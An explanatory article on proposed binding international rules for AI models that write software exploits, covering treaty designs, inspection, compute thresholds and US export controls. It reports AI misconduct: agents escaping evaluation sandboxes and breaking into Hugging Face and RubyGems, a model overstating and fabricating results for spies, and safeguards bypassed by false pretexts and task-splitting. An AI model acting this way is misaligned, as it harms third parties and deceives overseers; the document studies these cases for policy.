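# Binding international standards for AI models that can write software exploits: disclosure, testing, access and verification

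## What exploit-writing models can do and what binding rules on them would mean

Some AI models can find previously unknown software flaws and write working code that exploits them. Binding international standards for such models would be obligations between states covering what developers must disclose about a model, how testers examine it before release, who may use it, and how governments check that the others comply. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. A few laws, government orders and company promises cover parts of the subject, and the rest is still only proposed.

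### From flaw to exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. In a typical case, a program reserves memory for some data but does not check how much arrives, so the excess overwrites memory that holds something else. Usually this just crashes the program. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to do something such as run the attacker's program on another person's machine. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and so has not fixed, is called a zero-day.

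Turning a crash into an exploit has long been the hard part. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) separates a proof of concept, which shows only that someone can trigger the bug, from an exploit that could do harm. Between the two are stages of partial success, such as reading memory that should be off limits, altering it, and controlling what the program does. Modern browsers also run code from web pages in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that an attacker may need a second or third flaw to escape. All this takes skill and time, which is one reason most flaws never hurt anyone. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a spring 2026 analysis from Just Security, puts the share of discovered vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited at 5 to 6 percent.

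### Claude Mythos Preview

Until early 2026, models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the US developer Anthropic, had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. But when Anthropic's researchers asked the model to write exploits for the vulnerabilities it had found, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

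On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) re-ran the Firefox experiment with it and got 181 working exploits. They also ran it against roughly a thousand open-source projects, where it took full control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 had never done. In the public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without flagging it.

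A thousand runs of the model against OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. One exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user complete control of the machine took under a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way into a system and had a working exploit the next morning. The model could also write exploits for publicly known flaws, using the published fix to locate the flaw. That used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks, and machines remain vulnerable until their owners install the fix. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

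These are a company's figures about its own product. The 181 exploits ran in a test set-up without the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so they are not 181 ways to take over a real user's computer. In separate work, though, the model did chain four flaws together to escape a browser's sandboxes. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it held them in April. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, are suspicious of such claims in general, because developers with enormous capital needs have mixed their product launches with announcements that might count as "fear, uncertainty and doubt". That is a fair warning about motive, but the finding does not rest on Anthropic's word alone. The maintainers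 of OpenBSD and FFmpeg fixed real bugs. According to Just Security, the UK's AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found a "step up" over other models in its own assessment.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to do so to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make it better at patching. This makes a rule hard to draft, because the ability is part of a general-purpose product that many people want for ordinary reasons, and there is no separate "hacking model" to ban. The developer may also learn how well the model attacks only after training it.

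Defenders had already benefited from the weaker model, Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the Firefox team fixed a first batch of flaws that Anthropic had sent them in February, then built their own scaffold, the software around a model (tools, memory, instructions, checking steps) that lets it act on a task. Using Opus 4.6 in this scaffold, they found many more previously unknown vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did with earlier automated bug-finding tools, but concede that attackers may gain first.

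### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers had made serious use of a model before this. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks, and it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that the group had targeted roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

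Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People picked the targets and approved a few steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. To get past the model's training to refuse harmful requests, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

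The model frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check everything. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the campaigns seen so far targeted familiar weaknesses like unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet let attackers into systems where basic security is sound.

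The campaign complicates the case for rules specifically about exploit generation, which means a model's ability to turn known or newly found vulnerabilities into working exploits with little human help. Opus 4.6, which came out after the campaign, still had a success rate near zero when Anthropic tested it for this. A rule that applied only to models with high scores on such tests would presumably have missed the model that the spies used. They gained speed and volume from it. The public knows about the campaign only because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, could see the traffic, and chose to publish.

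### What a regime would have to contain

Any agreement on such models would need rules on disclosure, testing, access and verification.

Disclosure here mainly means capability disclosure, which is telling a government, an international body or the public what a model can do. Vulnerability disclosure is telling a product's maker, or an authority, about a flaw so that the maker can fix it. Anthropic did both in April 2026, when it told the public what Mythos Preview could do and told the OpenBSD developers where their bug was. The two can conflict, because a full account of what a model has achieved would reveal flaws that have not been fixed.

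Pre-release testing measures a model's dangerous abilities before people outside the developer can use it. It also measures the safeguards meant to stop misuse: refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks. A legal rule needs these tests to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the stated level of ability at which set duties apply. This is difficult because the results depend on the scaffold. Cheng and colleagues note that on one benchmark of browser flaws, only one model besides Mythos Preview reached full control, and it did so only inside a proprietary scaffold. A tester with a poor scaffold may therefore pass a model that a better-equipped attacker could use.

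Access rules determine who may use which models and abilities. Under tiered access, vetted users such as the defenders of critical systems get abilities that the developer withholds from the general public. Anthropic has run a three-tier scheme since October 2026, and it covers later models such as Claude Mythos 5.1. Tiers work only while the developer controls who can run the model. They can't restrict an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters and no one can undo the release.

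Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Testers examine the model they are given, but verifiers also have to find out whether there are undeclared models and whether the model in use is the one that was tested.

### What "binding" means

People use the word "binding" loosely. Rules on exploit-writing models could be set through four instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how easily they can be ended.

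| Instrument | Who owes the duty | What can follow a breach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have ratified it, towards one another | Protest, countermeasures, or the dispute procedure in the text | A state withdraws on the treaty's terms |
| Domestic law | Firms and people within one state's reach | Fines, court orders, prosecution | The legislature repeals or amends it |
| Export licence | Firms that want to supply foreigners | Penalties for the exporter, loss of the licence | The government lifts or changes the requirement |
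| Voluntary commitment | The firm that made it | Bad publicity, lost trust | The firm drops it |

A treaty binds governments, but it doesn't bind companies until each government turns it into domestic law. Domestic law can bind companies directly, but it creates no obligation to other governments. The European Union's AI Act, for example, binds firms that sell AI systems in the EU, but it gives the United States or China no claim if the EU stops enforcing it. A binding international standard for developers would therefore need both a treaty between states and a law in each state that courts can apply to firms.

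The export licence shows that a rule can be legally binding without an international agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski call the countries whose firms build the most capable models producer states, in practice the United States and China, and all other countries, to varying degrees, dependent states.

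Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back belongs in the bottom row. No law required it, and another developer with a similar model could have decided otherwise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, tests some companies' models before release by agreement with them. Before the June order, Just Security described the governance of such models as "fragmented and largely voluntary".

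### The one AI treaty

States have negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty is not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. China has not signed it and took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

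Even in force, the Convention would require little of the developer of an exploit-writing model. It applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The Convention's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) accepts that voluntary measures may be enough.

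The Convention's most promising provision for regulating exploit-writing models is Article 16, under which states must require testing of AI systems before first use "where appropriate". A government could decide that a model which breaks into other people's computers threatens their privacy, and that testing is appropriate, but it is not obliged to. The Convention sets no capability threshold and does not mention exploits, and its drafters said they did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such. R Street, a US think tank, welcomed five of the Convention's articles as cybersecurity measures, but these cover matters like labelling AI-generated content, protecting personal data and making AI systems reliable. None addresses a model's ability to attack other software.

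The Convention's exemptions remove much of its remaining coverage. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. This exemption would probably have applied to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still testing it internally. The Convention also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security, whoever carries it out. Opinio Juris criticises this as a blanket exemption in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). A model that serves both civilian and security purposes stays covered for its civilian uses, but state hacking, where exploits matter most, would mostly be exempt. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova reviewed the negotiating documents and found that the level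 of protection had fallen during the negotiations.

The treaty is binding but demands very little of its parties. It provides for no inspections. Each party reports on its own measures within two years, sets up its own oversight body, and settles disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

### Five views on what to do

Some advocates want a new treaty with an international inspectorate that could check what developers build. Others would leave control with the producer states and their allies, who would use export controls to decide which foreigners get the strongest models. A more modest proposal would have each country pass its own law and accept the others' test results. Sceptics of all such limits would rather put the effort into fixing software faster and hardening the systems that run on it. Dependent states want a guarantee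 that nobody will cut them off from models they may need for defence.

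## The case for a treaty with an international inspectorate

People in every country run much the same operating systems, browsers and software libraries, so an exploit that works in one country usually works in the others too. Even if a government regulates its own developers strictly, its hospitals and power companies will still face attacks from models built or run under laxer rules. This is the main argument for a treaty. WFM Canada's *Meet Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*, a post by campaigners for stronger world institutions, applies it to Mythos Preview, arguing that oversight needs common standards because cyber threats cross borders.

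Supporters of a treaty can point to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers worldwide. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

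If even one state lets a firm release an open-weight model that writes exploits, the refusals and account checks that other countries require of their own developers no longer help much. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals since 2023, add that competition between states may lead them all to neglect safety unless they accept limits together.

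The same pressure makes supporters doubt voluntary restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters on 16 September 2026 that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

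This argument also counts against a partial treaty, because a treaty that leaves out one capable state has the same gap. The usual answer is that very few developers matter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, since nobody else could afford to train the most capable models. That holds only while dangerous ability requires enormous computing power, and Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed this.

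### What Guterres and Bengio asked for

On 24 November 2026 Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier (the most capable) AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also called for a multilateral framework to manage those risks, with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because governments held the makers to account.

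A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres had urged member states to develop the framework within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. He suggested starting modestly, with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

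It is unclear whether Guterres meant a treaty. In Xinhua's account of his Council speech, he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons but did not use those words about frontier models. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke on 23 September at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance.

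A licence of this kind could directly cover models that write exploits, because Bengio's test is whether a system could cause large-scale harm by any means. A licensing body could therefore refuse a model solely because of the exploits it could write. In the same speech, Bengio complained of agents that had launched "coordinated cyberattacks". The duty to prove safety before training also matters. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

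At that meeting, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

### Four designs

Neither Guterres nor Bengio offered a treaty text, but others have worked out designs. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would require strict oversight once a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Belfield proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and a Secure Chips Agreement would control who may import the best AI chips.

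The strictest design is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI offers the draft as an illustration and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

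The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both leading powers, the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that inspectors can verify and independent auditors can check. Rules based on their model could cover exploit-writing at either stage.

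Game theory allows for joint restraint between states on two conditions. Each state must prefer it to racing ahead alone, and each must be confident enough that the other is also holding back. If racing alone looks better, a state will cheat even on a partner it trusts. Wagman (2026) addresses the second condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require trust.

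The preference for restraint is the harder condition to meet for exploit-writing models. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, has no reason to build it first, but a state that alone had the best exploit-writing model could spy on all the others and survive. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from this kind of advantage, arguing that states invest so much in AI because it could greatly amplify their power.

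The table compares the conditional treaty, Belfield's two institutions and the MIRI draft.

| Design | Trigger | Main duties | Institution | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training compute above a threshold | Audits of the model, the developer's information security and its governance | International network of AI security institutes | The network can pause development |
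| Belfield | Training compute, at first 10²⁶ operations | Advance notice, security measures, data-centre reports, tests before release | International AI Agency that certifies national regimes | No imports of advanced chips |
| MIRI draft | Limits on training compute, and on chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | No steps towards superintelligence, and monitoring of larger clusters | International Superintelligence Agency | No AI chips for non-parties, and "protective actions" |

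### Computing power as a trigger

All three count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield concedes that a trigger based on a model's abilities would be more direct. But governments often learn what a model can do only after training, when someone may already be able to steal or misuse it. Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will take before it starts.

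There is no agreed threshold for how much training computation should bring a model under regulation. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶. According to Belfield, training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest proposed threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that was no use for breaking into computer systems.

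Training compute is a crude measure of a model's ability to write exploits. A compute threshold would probably cover a model like Mythos Preview, whose skill at attack came from general gains in coding and reasoning, because such gains tend to follow from larger training runs. But it would also cover large models that are not especially good at attack, and it would miss any improvement that needs no training. For example, a better scaffold can make an existing model a far more capable attacker.

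The MIRI draft has this gap. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques, such as prompting, that don't change a trained model's parameters, so it presumably excludes most work on scaffolds too.

The conditional treaty deals with the problem better because it uses computing power only to select models for audit. The audit results then determine whether development continues. Several proposals in the review would have testers look for dangerous abilities, and the standard list includes "cyber-offense". An exploit-writing model could therefore fail its audit even if nobody feared that it was close to superintelligence. The treaty would still need to define unacceptable cyber risk, and the review acknowledges that testing is an immature science. It quotes the UK's AI security institute, which says tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

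If tests cannot settle the matter, someone has to carry the burden of proof. One view in the review is that governments need tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Another, which Bengio shares, is that developers should have to supply positive evidence of safety. A government could meet the burden more easily for exploits than for, say, biological weapons, because a test can show whether an exploit works on its target, though a test target may lack the defences of a real one. A model's correct answers about biology do not show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

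### What developers would have to do

Belfield's scheme would tighten in stages. At first, developers would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later, they would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, like the "safety cases" that nuclear plant operators write. Eventually, they might need approval to start. Large data centres would report how customers used their chips, and auditors would check the reports. Finally, regulators could block the release of a model that had done badly in independent tests.

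Two of these duties bear directly on exploit-writing. The power to refuse release would stop a developer from selling the ability to anyone who can pay. The security duties would make the model harder to steal, which matters just as much because a thief would get it without any of the safeguards. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company met the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably thwart criminal syndicates or insiders. Resisting a state's intelligence service requires the fourth or fifth level.

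Most of the MIRI draft is aimed at superintelligence rather than exploit-writing models. Its parties would promise not to engage in or permit work that "materially advance[s]" towards superintelligence, and the treaty would presume that any unauthorised development above its limits had that aim. An exploit-writing model above the limits would be illegal because of its size, not its ability to write exploits. A developer could train a smaller model to write exploits without breaching the limits.

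MIRI's draft treaty would allow unmonitored clusters with up to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed it would need about 200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. That rules out secret training on the scale that worries MIRI. But an attacker who already has a model only needs to run it, and 16 H100s are enough to run many existing large open-weight models.

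### Who would inspect, and who could stop them

Scholefield and colleagues would have a network of national AI security institutes carry out the inspections, which is quicker because several of the institutes already exist. Belfield would also start from the institutes' network and build the international agency gradually, through shared tests and trial inspections of data centres. The power to pause development would be new, however. Even CAISI's tests are voluntary, and it is hard to imagine the US government letting a foreign institute halt an American training run.

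MIRI's proposed treaty would create a central agency with three bodies, copied from the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. All parties would meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each. A technical secretariat would do the daily work under an executive council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members.

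A simple majority of the council could order a challenge inspection of a state that others suspect of cheating. The draft gives nobody a veto, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections even harder to block. A challenge inspection demanded by one party goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within twelve hours. However, no party demanded one in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments were evidently reluctant to accuse one another in this way, and a voting rule cannot remove that reluctance.

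The penalties rely heavily on restricting access to chips. Under Belfield's agreement, a state without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Under the MIRI draft, non-parties could not own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. These restrictions would hurt countries that must import chips more than countries that design or make their own, and the latter have the strongest models.

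MIRI's "protective actions" are meant for a much greater danger than exploit-writing. In its notes, MIRI compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and says that parties must treat it accordingly. No government would apply that standard to a firm whose model breaks into web browsers. The power to pause such a model's development or refuse its release is a more credible penalty.

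### Lessons from the weapons treaties

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield copies this bargain by having his proposed agency both monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. He also thinks that AI may be easier to control through its supply chain than nuclear technology is. Each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

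Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. An AI inspectorate would need such access from the start, because its main worry would be undeclared models.

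The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel in one respect, because it covers chemicals that industry uses every day. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and amounts that fit that purpose. Separate lists of chemicals determine which factories must report and admit inspectors. A treaty on exploit-writing models could likewise ban building or supplying any model for unlawful intrusion, and use a list of tested abilities to decide which developers get inspected. This would still permit defensive work, which requires much the same abilities as attack.

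The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how a treaty without inspectors can fail. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose government and business secrets.

An international inspectorate would have most of its influence before and during the training of an exploit-writing model. Training resembles a nuclear programme because it requires a large, expensive facility and chips from very few suppliers. The finished model is more like a germ, since it is easy to hide and copy, and is useful for defence as well as attack. The inspectorate could therefore do very little after someone had leaked or published the model's parameters.

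### Are treaties too slow?

According to MIRI's notes, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before concluding the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is still not in force two years after it opened for signature. AI models advance much faster, with only a few months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

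Supporters reply that only the main text has to be slow to change. The parties can put thresholds and definitions in technical annexes and amend them without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the conference could revise annexes on the council's recommendation. Where delay would endanger security, the agency's director-general could immediately change the limits on training compute, the size of monitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority vote would decide.

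Quick amendment would suit a treaty on these models. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the compute threshold every year and an argument that regulators may have to revise it every couple of months, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Existing treaties have changed more slowly, even with simplified procedures. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list. The convention's parties agreed in November 2019 to add such agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

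The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Its parties can tighten the limits on a listed substance by a qualified majority vote, and the new limits bind all of them about six months later. Adding a new substance requires an amendment that each state must ratify for itself. A similar AI treaty could lower a compute threshold or a test score quickly, but covering a new kind of dangerous ability would require ratification. The drafters should therefore name exploit generation in the original text. The emergency powers in the MIRI draft would not help, because the director-general could change only three limits, and none of them is a test of what a model can do.

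Annexes that an international official could change would keep a treaty from going out of date, but the treaty would still take just as many years to create. Signing it would also be a bigger commitment, because a legislature would have to agree in advance to let that official change what its companies may do.

### Relaxing the limits and leaving

A treaty that restricts a useful technology also needs rules for loosening the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval power, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate withdrawal by individual states.

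Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used for training, and asks when the parties should raise the cap. A good condition for raising it would track the level of risk, let everyone see whether it had been met, respect the parties' sovereignty and have some precedent. These aims conflict. For instance, an expiry date is easy to verify but does not depend on the level of risk, and developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to race. Letting an expert council decide might track risk better, but governments may not want to hand over the decision.

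He recommends a compromise in which the limits would hold for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions for safe development that apply afterwards. A state could withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke suggests four months' notice for such withdrawals. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has fallen well behind, then acquires enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. A party that feared being overtaken would need to be free of the limits by the time the data centre was ready, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That is short by general standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that an earlier study compared, but slightly longer than the three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

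The same reasoning implies a shorter notice period for exploit-writing models. A rival could improve its attacks with a new scaffold or further training, without building a new data centre, so a party that had to wait four months might fall behind. However, shortening the notice period also weakens the treaty's restraint on all parties.

Leaving out an exit clause would not solve this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally leave a treaty without such a clause only if all the other parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also plead a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. States do dispute withdrawals. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty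 in 2003, and the UN still does not accept its withdrawal as legitimate.

The chip rules in Belfield's design and the MIRI draft would also discourage withdrawal, because a state that left could lose its supply of advanced chips. Finke counts society's resilience to stronger cyberattacks as part of the preparedness that might justify loosening the limits. For exploit-writing models, the parties could measure some of this resilience directly, for example by tracking how quickly hospitals, banks and power grid operators install fixes once they are available.

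## The case for export controls by producer states and their allies

A state whose companies build the strongest models can control their export without waiting for a treaty. It already has export laws and jurisdiction over the developers, and it does not need rivals to agree. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market worldwide with a single letter, three days after their release.

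Woodward and Rogoyski describe frontier AI as a chokepoint, because a few firms in one or two countries control access to it. Governments have exploited such positions before, for example by cutting states off from financial messaging networks. A government in this position doesn't need inspectors in foreign data centres, because the companies it has to watch are at home, where it can demand their records and prosecute them.

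The value of this depends on how far ahead those companies are. In July 2026 the British and American AI security institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 recent flaws in V8, a browser component that runs code from web pages. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures compare what the models can do, not what ordinary customers get. Even so, defenders with access to the closed models had a head start.

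In its spring analysis of Mythos Preview, Just Security warned that restricting release "only buys time", since Chinese developers had repeatedly matched American models within months. An advocate of controls can accept that, because a few months help if defenders use them to fix software. Meanwhile, the producer state can offer allies access as part of a wider agreement.

### How an export licence works

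In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. A company that wants to export something looks it up and then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use, any of which can make a licence necessary. BIS and other departments review the application and can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is punishable by up to twenty years in prison. The rules still apply once the item is abroad, so a German buyer may need American permission to resell it.

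When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. This "deemed export" rule matters a great deal to AI developers because so many of their engineers are foreign nationals.

BIS normally changes its list through published rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

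### From chips to weights

American controls on AI began in October 2022 with advanced chips bound for China. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended them to model weights, the parameters learned in training. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, and states under an arms embargo faced near-total restriction. Allies in the middle tier, whose chip imports were capped, were among the rule's critics.

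The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open ones. The second exemption was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. Under a licence requirement like this, more closed models automatically become exempt as open models improve.

In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration did not replace the rule, but the underlying export law remained.

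However, a control on weights does not stop a foreigner from using a model. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and get answers, and the weights never move. The online magazine Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Weight controls can stop a developer from placing a copy in a foreign data centre or selling one to a foreign government. They would not have stopped the espionage group of 2025, because it used Claude Code as a customer.

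### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government learned of their report.

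On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence to give foreign users access to two of its models. The requirement also covered the company's own foreign staff in the United States. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models within hours.

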